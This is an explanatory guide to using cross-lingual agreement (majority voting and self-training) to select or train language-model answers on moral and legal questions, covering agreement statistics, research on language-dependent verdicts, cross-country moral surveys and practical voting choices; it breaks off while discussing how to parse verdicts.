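# Using cross-lingual agreement to select or train AI answers on moral and legal questions

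## What cross-lingual agreement methods do

Cross-lingual agreement methods ask a language model the same question in several languages and use the overlap between its answers to decide which one to keep. Language models learn from text that usually contains far more English than, say, Swahili. A model's answer can change with the language of the question, and on moral questions it often does, as Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *One Model, Many Morals* for 13 models in six languages.

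*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a case in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the ultimatum when given the story in English but sided with the parents when given it in Chinese. Li and colleagues tested nine models with every combination of English and Chinese as the language of the story and of the model's written reasoning. Up to 16.2% of verdicts changed with the language for the steadiest model, and up to 36.5% for the least steady.

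A developer who sees such a conflict can use it in two ways. One is voting, in which the system asks the unchanged model the question in, say, five languages and returns the majority verdict. The other is training, in which the developer treats the majority verdict as correct and adjusts the model until the other languages produce it too. Voting requires extra computation each time somebody asks a question, while training requires it only once. After training, the user gets a single answer with no sign that the answers ever differed.

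Both are attractive because they need no labels, which are verdicts that people outside the model have attached to questions. Labels on moral and legal questions are expensive because someone qualified has to read the facts and reach a view in each language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, note that annotators proficient in several languages are costly and hard to find. Experts also disagree, so a second lawyer may reject the first one's label. Researchers often use existing verdicts instead. Li and colleagues took the reference verdicts for 847 of their dilemmas from Reddit commenters, a group they note was self-selected. Agreement, by contrast, can be scored from five translations and fifty runs of the model, whether or not the question has a right answer.

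### One dilemma, fifty answers

Suppose a developer asks a model about the paternity-test dilemma ten times in each of five languages and records each answer only as permitting or not permitting the parents' condition.

| Language | Not permitted | Permitted | Commonest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 1 | not permitted |
| Spanish | 8 | 2 | not permitted |
| Hindi | 6 | 4 | not permitted |
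| Swahili | 4 | 6 | permitted |
| Chinese | 2 | 8 | permitted |
| All samples | 29 | 21 | not permitted |

Ten runs in one language can differ because of sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software randomly draws one based on those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely word, and reruns are almost identical.

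Self-consistency means sampling a model several times on one question and keeping the most common answer. In English, the result is "not permitted" by nine to one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, because otherwise software cannot identify equivalent answers. A moral answer may run to several paragraphs, so it must be reduced to a verdict before it can be counted.

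A majority vote across languages then counts one verdict per language, which here gives "not permitted" by three to two. Combining all fifty samples gives the pooled answer distribution, which is 58% "not permitted" and 42% "permitted".

The agreement rate is the share of language pairs whose verdicts match. Five languages make ten pairs. English, Spanish and Hindi form three matching pairs, and Swahili and Chinese form one, so the rate is 40%. Under a stricter measure, a question counts only if all the languages match, so this one scores zero. Papers use both measures, so a reported "consistency" of 60% means little without knowing which one was used.

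Some matches also happen by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for panels of human raters, corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the agreement rate averaged over many questions, and $P_e$ is the rate that would arise if every language drew its verdicts at random in the overall proportions. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. If 70% of pairs match and half of all verdicts are "permitted", $P_e$ is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 50\%$ and kappa is $0.20/0.50 = 0.4$. If 70% of pairs still match but 80% of verdicts are "permitted", $P_e$ rises to 68% and kappa drops to $0.02/0.32$, about 0.06.

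Fu and Liu treated each language as a rater and asked five models to judge whether given answers were correct, on five tasks and in 25 languages overall. Kappa averaged about 0.3. None of the tasks was a moral one, but the results show how kappa's correction for chance agreement behaves when most verdicts are the same. On summaries, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.54, and Aya-Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, had 0.34. Every summary in the test was a reference answer, so "correct" was always the right verdict. Aya-Expanse gave it 89.9% of the time and GPT-4o 65.6%. These figures imply that Aya-Expanse's verdicts matched across languages roughly 88% of the time and GPT-4o's roughly 79%. Aya-Expanse has the lower kappa despite agreeing more often because a model that answers "correct" nine times in ten will often match itself by chance. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without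 the raw agreement rate and the share of each verdict.

Entropy measures how widely a set of answers is spread. For verdicts $y$ with shares $p(y)$,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when all samples give the same verdict. With two possible verdicts, it peaks at one bit when the samples split evenly. In the table, the English samples have an entropy of 0.47 bits, the Hindi samples 0.97 and the pooled samples 0.98.

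A pseudo-label is one of the model's own answers that training treats as correct. In the example, the pseudo-label is "not permitted", which won by three votes to two, and training on it would push the Swahili and Chinese answers toward it. If majority verdicts match a competent lawyer's on 650 of 1,000 legal questions, the other 350 pseudo-labels train the model to give wrong answers.

High-resource languages have a lot of text in the training data and low-resource languages have little. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Prompting*, counted a language as high-resource if it made up more than 4% of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that developers commonly train on. Models can perform much worse in low-resource languages. In their tests, when GPT-3.5 reasoned in the language of the question, it solved 70.0% of school maths problems in German and 10.4% of the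 same problems in Telugu.

### Stability, agreement and correctness

Stability means that the model gives the same verdict when rerun on an identical prompt. Agreement means that it gives the same verdict across languages. Correctness means that the verdict matches a standard outside the model, which may be a statute, a court's ruling, or the judgement of a specified group of people. A developer can check stability with reruns and agreement with translations, but needs labels to check correctness.

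A model can give the same answer every time within each language and still give different answers across languages. If all ten samples in English, Spanish and Hindi gave "not permitted" and all ten in Swahili and Chinese gave "permitted", the entropy within each language would be zero and the pooled entropy 0.97 bits. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so random sampling explains little of the flipping they saw. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) reports that a mid-sized model's answers to maths problems matched more often within a language than across languages, based on 32 samples per question in each language.

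Instability in a model's answers can also look like disagreement between languages. If a model answers "permitted" 60% of the time and "not permitted" 40% of the time in both English and Arabic, one sample from each language will match only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), even though the language makes no difference. An agreement rate computed from single samples mixes this instability with any real effect of language, and only rerunning the question in each language can separate them.

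The dangerous combination is full agreement on a wrong answer. This could happen if a legislature raised the notice a landlord must give from one month to two, and all of a model's training text predated the change. If a tenant asked whether one month's notice was lawful, the model would answer yes on every run and in every language. The answer would be wrong even though the vote was unanimous, the agreement rate was 100%, and the entropy was zero. Adding more languages would not help, because every answer would rely on the same outdated rule.

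Real models make shared errors too, and Fu and Liu warn that high consistency can come from judgements that are wrong in every language. Across five models, they found that the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa in yes/no judgements ranged from −0.5 to 0.7 depending on the task. Five models are too few to say much about any single task, but this range does not support the idea that more consistent models are reliably more accurate.

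Evidence closer to moral questions comes from Li and colleagues' study of 1,048 Chinese dilemmas. The reference verdicts, which derive from human annotations, blame the person telling the story half the time. The 13 models did so 29.7% of the time on average, and every model fell below the human rate. The average model therefore cleared someone whom the reference verdict blamed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Most models became more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, so pooling the two languages would not remove the leniency. One can argue that the annotators were too harsh and the models are right. That argument is available for a family quarrel but not for a legal notice period, which is a large part of why correctness is much harder to pin down for moral questions than for legal ones.

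### From one language to training across many

The idea that agreement might indicate correctness came from work in a single language. Wang and colleagues, at Google, drew 40 samples per question and kept the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They reasoned that sound lines of reasoning converge on one answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to land on the same wrong answer. Voting can therefore pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong. If 40% of samples give the right number and the rest split evenly among six wrong ones, each wrong number gets only 10%. LaMDA, an older Google model, got 17.1% of the GSM8K problems right with a single answer and 27.7% with voting.

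A moral or legal verdict has only two or three options, so wrong answers can't spread across many of them. If 40% of samples give the right one of two verdicts and 60% give the wrong one, a large vote will almost always pick the wrong one. Repeated sampling can then only strengthen the model's existing lean. The 2022 results fit this. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several flips, a small model named UL2 scored 50.4% without voting and 50.5% with it. PaLM, which already answered 75.3% of the yes/no questions in a commonsense test correctly, rose to 81.6% with voting. Sampling in other languages might help because the model may lean differently there, though it may not lean toward the right verdict more often.

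In 2023, Qin and colleagues extended voting to answers produced in different languages. Their method has the model work through a problem in several languages and keeps the most common answer. On MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated by humans into ten other languages, it beat single-language self-consistency by about 4.5% on average. Adding high-resource languages to the vote raised accuracy, while adding low-resource ones lowered it. The tests covered only maths and commonsense questions.

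Later work used the vote for training. In *CALM*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) sampled answers in several languages, treated the majority answer as correct, and trained the model to prefer it over the other answers. On medical exam questions in English and Chinese, the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 58.2% to 61.5%. The researchers aimed the method at questions whose answers do not depend on culture, and they acknowledge that the majority answer is sometimes false.

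Elhady and colleagues (2026) reward agreement directly, without picking a single winning answer. In their main version, the model's reward for an answer rises with that answer's share of the pooled distribution. They started from 1,000 English maths questions without solutions, which the model translated itself. Average accuracy on MGSM rose by between 7.8 and 21.7 points, with the largest gain in the largest of three models. In the middle-sized model, answers agreed more both within and across languages after training, but accuracy in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%. The method assumes that answers reduce to a common form, such as a number, that software can compare across languages. Verdicts can meet that condition, but Elhady and colleagues leave tasks whose answers nobody can verify to future work, and those include most moral questions and many legal ones.

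## Decide which questions should have one answer in every language

Voting and training both push a model towards a single verdict, which helps only when the question should have one. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, argue that consistency across languages is desirable where an outside standard fixes the answer, but can distort judgements that rest on a particular society's norms. So a developer has to sort the questions into these two kinds before voting or training, and preferably before seeing any verdicts, because afterwards it is tempting to call every awkward disagreement cultural.

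Most normative questions fall into one of three classes. A fixed question has the same answer in every language because it names the law that applies or concerns the facts of a particular case. A place-dependent question has a definite answer in each place but doesn't specify the place. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree even when they know the place and the facts.

The sorting takes four steps.

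1. Separate the legal part from the moral part. The paternity-test dilemma contains both: whether the law lets the family commission a test, and whether the parents are right to demand one.
2. Look for the locale, meaning the place whose law or customs govern the question. If it is missing, fill in two or three different countries. If a competent person's answer changes, the question is place-dependent.
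3. With the locale and the facts filled in, ask whether competent people working from the same sources would reach the same verdict. If they would, the question is fixed.
4. If they would still split, the question is contested.

Specifying the locale comes before testing for disagreement because people often seem to differ in values when a question doesn't say which place it is about. For example, two lawyers who disagree about whether an employer may read staff email may be thinking of different countries.

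"Under German law, is a will valid if the person wrote it by hand and nobody witnessed it?" is a fixed question because the answer is the same for a Turkish speaker and a Spanish speaker. If a model says yes in four languages and no in English, at least one of those answers is wrong. The question has a right answer, though the majority answer may not be it. Questions about the facts of a case are also fixed, such as whether the bank records in the file show that a tenant paid before the deadline.

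If the law of a named country is unsettled, the right answer to a fixed question about it is "no verdict" in every language. When a fixed question concerns the wording of a document, developers should translate the question but keep the disputed clause in its original language. A dispute over a German contract may depend on one German word, so translating the contract would change the question.

### When the question leaves out the place

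The same question about the will could be asked without "under German law". France and Germany both accept a handwritten will without witnesses. Section 2231 of the German Civil Code, as reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 2231 BGB*, allows a person to make an ordinary will either before a notary or by a declaration made alone under section 2247. According to the Bayerische Justiz's *Hinweise zur Abfassung von letztwilligen Verfügungen*, guidance from Bavaria's justice authorities, the person must write the second kind entirely by hand and sign it at the end. Nobody else has to take part, according to Stadt Gerlingen's *Eigenhändiges Testament*, a German town's advice to residents. Article 970 of the French Civil Code requires only that the person write the whole will by hand, date it and sign it.

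In England and Wales the same piece of paper is generally not a valid will, because section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 requires the person to sign, or acknowledge their signature, in front of two witnesses present at the same time. There are narrow exceptions, such as for soldiers on active service.

Suppose a user asks whether a will is valid without naming a country, and a model answers yes in French and German but no in English. Each answer may be correct for the country the model associates with that language. The disagreement may mean that the model has learned all three countries' laws and is guessing which one applies. A majority vote would return "yes", and a German speaker living in Manchester who relied on it could leave an invalid will. Adding more languages to the vote would only change which country's law the answer follows.

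The model's guess about the place is also unreliable, because people speak English in London, Dublin and Sydney, and two Spanish speakers in a dispute may live in Madrid and Mexico City. Agreement across languages isn't reassuring either, because the model may apply the English witness rule in every language, including German.

A developer can find the cause by naming the place in the question and running it again. With three languages and two places, there are six prompts. If the model answers yes for Germany and no for England and Wales in all three languages, its answers are correct and the only fault was that the original question didn't name a place. If it still answers no for Germany when asked in English, that is an error, because the question now has one correct answer. The developer combines the answers for each place separately in a later step.

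It also matters which place the system asks about. Under the Wills Act 1963, a court in England can accept a will that followed the formal rules of the country where the person made it, lived or held citizenship. A handwritten will that a British citizen made in Berlin can therefore be valid in London. A system that asks only which country the user is in may apply the wrong rules to the will. Even neighbouring countries that both accept handwritten wills differ in detail. Article 970 of the French Civil Code requires a date, whereas an undated German will stays valid if the time and place can be established some other way, according to *Holographic Will (Eigenhändiges Testament)*, a law firm's summary.

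### How people's moral choices differ between countries

Contested questions are harder because nobody can look up the answer, but researchers can measure how people answer them. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the player decides which of two groups it should spare. The game ran in ten languages, and players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

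The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the number of characters, their age and whether they were crossing the road legally, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. For example, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

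Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its players had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule, and its players had a much weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Awad told MIT News that people broadly shared the main preferences, but that the strength of those preferences varied between countries.

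These groups follow place more closely than language. Spain is grouped with Portugal and other European countries, while the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America form their own group. The same three groups appeared when the researchers included only players who looked at the pictures and never opened the written descriptions. A model that gives the same moral verdicts to all Spanish speakers cannot match the preferences of both Spain and Mexico.

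The players chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. The researchers describe them as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. Such people may differ less from country to country than the general population does, in which case the study understates how much countries differ.

The same website also offered three trolley dilemmas, in which a person can let a runaway trolley kill five workers or act so that it kills one. In Switch, acting means diverting the trolley onto a side track where one worker stands. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In Footbridge, the person has to push a large man into the trolley's path. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers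 from 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Acceptance varied a great deal, though, and people in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one for five than people in China or Japan.

### Universalist and pluralist readings

A universalist holds that a moral question has one right answer for everybody, even if some societies have not reached it. The shared order in all 42 countries is good evidence for a common way of thinking about harm. Awad and colleagues prefer to explain this order by basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. In the self-driving-car game, none of six personal characteristics, including sex, income and religiosity, reversed any preference.

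The remaining variation is in strength, and a universalist can explain much of it without supposing that morality itself differs. Players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. They may share everyone else's principle that people deserve blame for breaking rules that others keep, but live where fewer people keep them. Other variation looks like bias. Players from countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to saving high-status characters. If living with inequality teaches people that an executive's life is worth more than a homeless person's, a model has no reason to learn that from them. Disagreement alone does not show that nobody is right, since people once disagreed about slavery.

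The pluralist replies that a shared order does not settle any single case. A user who asks about Footbridge wants to know whether to push. On average 51% say yes, but countries differ so much that the majority says yes in some and no in others. People who agree that numbers, age and personal duty all matter still have to decide how much each one counts, and no experiment or proof can settle that. A pluralist sees no error in the weaker preference for the young in collectivist countries, which Awad and colleagues link to the respect those societies owe their older members.

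Everyday cases show this better than trolley problems do. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* cites a study by Miller and Bersoff that asked people in India and the United States about a man who is carrying the ring to his friend's wedding and has lost his train ticket. He can steal a ticket from a rich man or miss the wedding. More broadly, according to the article, people in collectivist cultures give more weight to relationships in such choices. Someone whose community will hold him to his duty to his friend needs advice that takes that duty seriously, and a single worldwide verdict on theft might not do that.

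The two readings differ on whether people would still weight things differently if they all shared the same circumstances. The game gives the pluralist some support, because every player was given the same facts and the countries still differed. It doesn't settle the matter, because players also draw on their own experience of roads, courts and neighbours. If circumstances do explain the differences, the two readings differ less in practice, because the right answer would depend on local conditions and the question would belong with the place-dependent ones.

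Neither universalists nor pluralists want a verdict to change only because the language did. A resident of Brussels who asks about her own family in French and then in Dutch has the same family, neighbours and law both times. Universalists want one answer because they think there is only one, while pluralists want the answer to fit her community, which is the same in both languages. So variation across languages is worth protecting only if it reflects how communities actually judge.

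### Whether models vary the way people do

Farid and colleagues tested this most directly, in the latest version of their study. They used 13 open models, which anyone can download, from Mistral 7B (2023) to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 (2026). The languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers machine-translated three sets of moral questions, two from English and one from Chinese, into the other languages. A fourth set, UniMoral, includes judgements made by speakers of each language, so a model's answers can be compared with local judgements in every language.

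On the questions that originated in English, models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish 18% of the time and from those in Chinese 21% of the time. If those differences reflected local values, the models should match Hindi speakers' judgements in Hindi about as well as they match English speakers' judgements in English, but they didn't. The researchers measured the match with weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each verdict, it combines how often the model was right when it gave that verdict with how many of the cases that deserved the verdict received it. It then averages the results across verdicts, giving more weight to the more common ones.

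| Language | Match with native speakers' judgements (weighted F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The Hindi score is low enough to suggest a simpler problem than a difference in values. On a set of two-option questions with evenly split answers, a program that always picked the same option would score about 0.33. Some models may have been picking the same option nearly every time, or producing answers that the software could not read. In the one worked example that Farid and colleagues print, the Hindi answer contained no readable verdict.

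In that example, someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer is overworked and taking a break. The model had to say whether this was a reasonable explanation. In Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish it said yes. In Arabic it said no, because the trainer could no longer train effectively and so there was no point in continuing with her. The model seems to have misread the story, and nothing in its answer reflects a value held by Arabic speakers. A developer who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell this.

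The reasoning behind the verdicts differed less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label the ethical theories in explanations from their best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B. Reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in five languages, with 38% to 56% of the weight, while reasoning from duties led in Hindi with 38%. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with the labels. But the explanations all came from one model, and they may not reflect how it reached its verdicts.

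The researchers also tested whether the moral values of the people who judged each UniMoral dilemma predicted which action the models chose. Concern for care and harm was not a significant predictor in any of the six languages, and no value was significant in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the test could have missed a modest effect, so the lack of a significant link is weaker evidence than the gap in the scores. Larger models did not reliably do better either. Larger Qwen3.5 models did much better than small ones in Arabic and Hindi, but the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did worse in both languages than some smaller versions.

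Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, covered far more languages with a narrower set of questions. They turned the Moral Machine's scenarios into 460 short texts, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the two options in both orders. Each prompt ended with "it should save", so the model had to complete the sentence with a choice. They tested 19 models dating from 2022 to 2024, from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1.

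For each model and language the researchers computed six shares, such as how often the model saved the young rather than the old. They then measured the distance from the human shares:

$$\text{MIS}(p_h, p_m) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6} (p_{h,i} - p_{m,i})^2}$$

Here $p_{h,i}$ is the human share on feature $i$ and $p_{m,i}$ is the model's. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 2.45 is the maximum. A model that was off by 25 percentage points on every feature would score about 0.61. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6 overall. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it picked the same side nearly every time. For example, it saved humans over pets in 100% of cases. A model therefore does better on this measure by reproducing the spread of human opinion than by always siding with the majority. That is sensible for testing whether a model represents a population, but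 it is a poor way to judge whether the one answer a user receives is good.

Most of the models' preferences shifted clearly with the language, but the shifts don't resemble the way human preferences vary between countries. Jin and colleagues grouped languages by the preferences of Llama 3.1 70B, the model that best matched human preferences. Hungarian was grouped with Kazakh and Uyghur, and Chinese with English and Finnish. In the human data, Taiwan is in the Eastern cluster and the English-speaking countries are in the Western one.

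Jin and colleagues found almost no relation between how many people speak a language and how well most models matched human preferences in it. Llama 3.1 70B was further from human preferences in English (a distance of 0.58) than in Luxembourgish (0.37). This does not necessarily contradict the English advantage that Farid and colleagues report, because the two studies measure different things. Jin and colleagues compare average shares over hundreds of formulaic choices, while Farid and colleagues check individual verdicts on varied dilemmas, where each misread story lowers the score. The number of speakers is also only a rough stand-in for the amount of training text. Hindi, for example, has hundreds of millions of speakers but far less text online than that number would suggest.

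Some of the shifts between languages come from wording alone. Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and ran them on two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five paraphrases produced the same choice in 75.9% of cases. In the remaining quarter or so, the choices varied more, even though the language stayed the same. A translation changes the wording at least as much as a paraphrase does. Before attributing a difference between Hindi and English answers to the language, a developer should know how much the Hindi answers change when the question is rephrased in Hindi.

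Vicario and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, with representative surveys. They gave it 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about how justifiable actions such as tax cheating, divorce or euthanasia are, on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran each question ten times in each language, then calculated a score for each country, weighting each language by the number of people there who had taken the survey in it.

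The answers varied by language and matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The method can't distinguish between countries surveyed in the same language, so Argentina, Chile and Mexico, which were all surveyed in Spanish, get identical model scores.

The results depended heavily on the kind of question. The model condemned cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar acts nearly everywhere, more harshly than most publics do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers varied much less between countries than people's answers do, and clustered around those typical of rich Western democracies. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than publics elsewhere, so only the finding that its answers varied less is safe to rely on. People in almost every country reject political violence,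 but the model's answers on it varied more, and many fell towards the middle of the scale.

A developer shouldn't decide by topic which questions need one answer. The surveys found little disagreement between countries about political violence, even though it sounds like a contested question. When people agree but the model's answers vary by language, the most likely explanation is that the model is unreliable, and taking a vote across languages is reasonable. Countries do differ on divorce, so a majority vote would suppress a real difference in people's views, and training on the result would teach the model to ignore it.

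These results give little support to the idea that a model answers in Hindi as Hindi speakers would. They cover models up to early 2026 but none of this year's strongest closed systems, and larger models may behave differently. Until someone shows that they do, it is better to treat a disagreement across languages on a contested question as unexplained than as cultural knowledge. The majority answer across languages is no better as a guide to what people believe, because a vote among languages does not sample people's opinions.

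### A decision table

It is worse to treat a place-dependent question as fixed than to treat a fixed question as contested. With the first mistake, the vote returns one country's law to everybody, and users get no warning. With the second, the user gets a vague answer to something a lawyer could have settled, which is annoying but easier to notice. When in doubt, it is safer to ask the user which place the question is about.

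| What the test turns up | Class | What disagreement across languages shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question names the place and facts, and experts with the same sources would agree | Fixed | At least one language is wrong | Vote or train towards agreement, and check a sample against the statute or the record |
| The question names the place, but its courts have not settled the point | Fixed, with "no verdict" as the answer | Some languages are overconfident | Keep "no verdict" as an option in the vote |
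| The answer changes when a different country is filled in | Place-dependent | The model may be guessing the place from the language, or may be wrong | Ask the user for the place, or answer for each likely place. Never pool across places |
| Informed people still split, and surveys find that countries differ | Contested | Misreading, wording or training data, unless the verdicts match local judgements | Set out the main considerations and who weighs them differently. Do not train on the majority verdict |
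| A moral question on which surveys find near-agreement in every country | Fixed for practical purposes | The model is probably unsteady | Vote, and compare the result with the survey |
| The question mixes law and morals | Split it | Nothing, until the parts are separate | Sort each part on its own |

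## Run a majority vote across languages

Voting suits fixed questions, along with moral questions on which surveys find near-agreement in every country. The developer has to choose the question's wording, the verdict options, the languages, the translation, the language the model reasons in, and the number of samples. They also have to decide how to read and count the answers, how to treat ties and missing verdicts, and what majority a verdict needs. Several of these choices can change the result on their own, so the developer should make them all before seeing any answers.

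Suppose a man throws a brick through the window of a politician's empty office to protest a rise in bus fares, and a user asks whether this was morally permissible. This is one of the moral questions with near-agreement, so a vote makes sense.

### Word the question and fix the options

The question has to include everything the answer depends on, including the place if the law is involved. In *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025) asked five models 100 legal questions in six languages, such as "Can I own a gun?", without naming a country. Qwen3, a Chinese model, scored poorly in Chinese, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to answer from Chinese law alone.

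Answers are more likely to agree across languages when the model has fewer options. When Fu and Liu asked models to judge answers as correct or incorrect, kappa across languages was usually higher than when the models graded them from 1 to 5. For the brick example, "permitted", "not permitted" and "no verdict" are enough. "No verdict" matters most on unsettled points of law, but it also lets the model avoid hard questions, so some developers will prefer to offer it only on legal questions.

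### Choose the languages and translate

An odd number of languages prevents ties when there are two options and every language votes. A language is worth including if the model understands it well enough to read the question correctly. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) found, as Qin and colleagues had, that including some languages makes a vote on maths problems worse.

For a legal question, the language of the relevant law belongs in the vote even if the model is weaker in it, because most of the statutes and commentary are in that language. English isn't always the best choice, since Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* that Llama and Gemini models gave steadier answers in English than in other languages, but not always more accurate ones.

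Adding languages also increases disagreement. On questions about social norms, *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) reports that prompting in several languages raised the entropy of four models' agreement with a norm to between 1.65 and 2.86 times what the best rival method achieved. The extra disagreement helps a developer find out whether a verdict is shaky, but it is harmful if it comes from misreading. A developer can limit that harm by giving less weight to votes in languages the model handles less well.

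Machine translation is cheap, but it can change the question. For example, translating "permissible" with a word that means "allowed by law" would turn the brick question from a moral one into a legal one. Li and colleagues translated their dilemmas with language models, then compared numerical representations of each version's meaning, tested whether the same moral considerations stood out in both, and had two bilingual people read a sample. They also repeated the experiment with Google Translate and got a similar pattern. Switching translators is a good test for developers too, because a verdict that changes with the translator is weak evidence about the effect of language.

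Translations of legal texts need a stricter check. The instructions for graders in *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for Swiss legal translation, cover accuracy, clarity and fidelity to Swiss legal conventions. A translation can read well and still break those conventions by using a term from another country's law.

### Choose the language the model reasons in

Translating a prompt usually changes both the language of the story and the language in which the model writes its reasoning. Li and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with English and Chinese, using instructions such as telling the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. They then changed one language at a time and measured how much the share of verdicts blaming the narrator shifted.

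| Dilemmas | Average shift when only the story's language changes | Average shift when only the reasoning language changes |
|---|---|---|
| From Reddit | 3.46 points | 7.16 points |
| From a Chinese collection | 3.34 points | 6.88 points |

Changing the reasoning language shifted the overall share about twice as much as changing the story's language, but it didn't flip more individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, every model's verdicts flipped about equally often under either change. On the Chinese dilemmas, verdicts from four of the nine models flipped clearly more often when the story's language changed.

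Both results can hold because flips can cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 dilemmas, a model reasoning in Chinese clears 14 people it blamed in English and blames six it had cleared. It has flipped 20 verdicts, for a net shift of eight points. If translating the story instead leads it to clear 11 and blame nine, it has again flipped 20 verdicts, but the net shift is only two points. Changing the reasoning language seems to shift a model's verdicts mostly in one direction, while changing the story's language shifts them about equally in both.

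The models' verdicts were mostly more lenient in Chinese. The language mainly changed how severe the verdicts were and had little effect on which moral considerations made them harsher. Rankings of those considerations had an average correlation of 0.88 between conditions. A vote that mixes English and Chinese reasoning therefore mixes two levels of severity, so the choice of languages partly determines how harsh the majority verdict is.

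Li and colleagues tested only two languages and models from 2025. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, so part of the tilt may come from less deliberation. Models also didn't always reason in the language they were told to use. Two could not be made to reason in Chinese, and the nine in the main experiment complied between 0% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, when told to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among the models that complied well, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on the Chinese dilemmas, by a factor of 1.62.

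A developer has three main options:

- **Reason in the language of the question.** This lets the languages differ most, but the model reasons worst in the languages it knows least.
- **Always reason in English.** This often helps weaker models. *ALARB* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic court cases, reports that Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, predicted many more verdicts fully correctly when it reasoned in English. The cost is that every vote then has the severity of the model's English reasoning, though verdicts can still flip with the language of the question.
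- **Keep the question in one language and vary only the reasoning.** No translator can then distort the question. Qin and colleagues did this, and so does one of the methods in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which draws one sample in each of 15 languages. That paper measures how varied the answers are, so it doesn't show whether a vote over them would be right.

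For a fixed legal question, accuracy matters more than variety, so English reasoning is a sensible default for a weak model. For a moral question, I would be wary of that default, because it determines how severe the verdict is without anyone having chosen that severity. Whichever option the developer picks, the software should check which language the model actually used.

### Sample and read the answers

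One run per language takes the least compute, and in maths more runs add little. With Gemma 2 9B, *Cross-Lingual Consistency* reached 90.8% with one sample in each of 11 languages and 91.6% with ten in each. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which splits the samples evenly across eight languages, reports that models generally needed 8 to 16 samples to beat a single answer at temperature zero. On moral questions, repeated runs are still worthwhile because they show how much the model's answers vary within each language.

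Asking for a short explanation with each verdict also helps. When Fu and Liu had GPT-4o explain its grades, kappa across languages rose in all four comparisons, in one case from 0.25 to 0.32. The explanation lets the developer see whether the model misread the story.

Software then has to turn each answer into a verdict, and simply counting "yes" and "no" can give the wrong result. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models to up to 105 moral stories in six languages. They classified many replies in two ways, by the opening "yes" or "no" and by having a language model judge the whole sentence.

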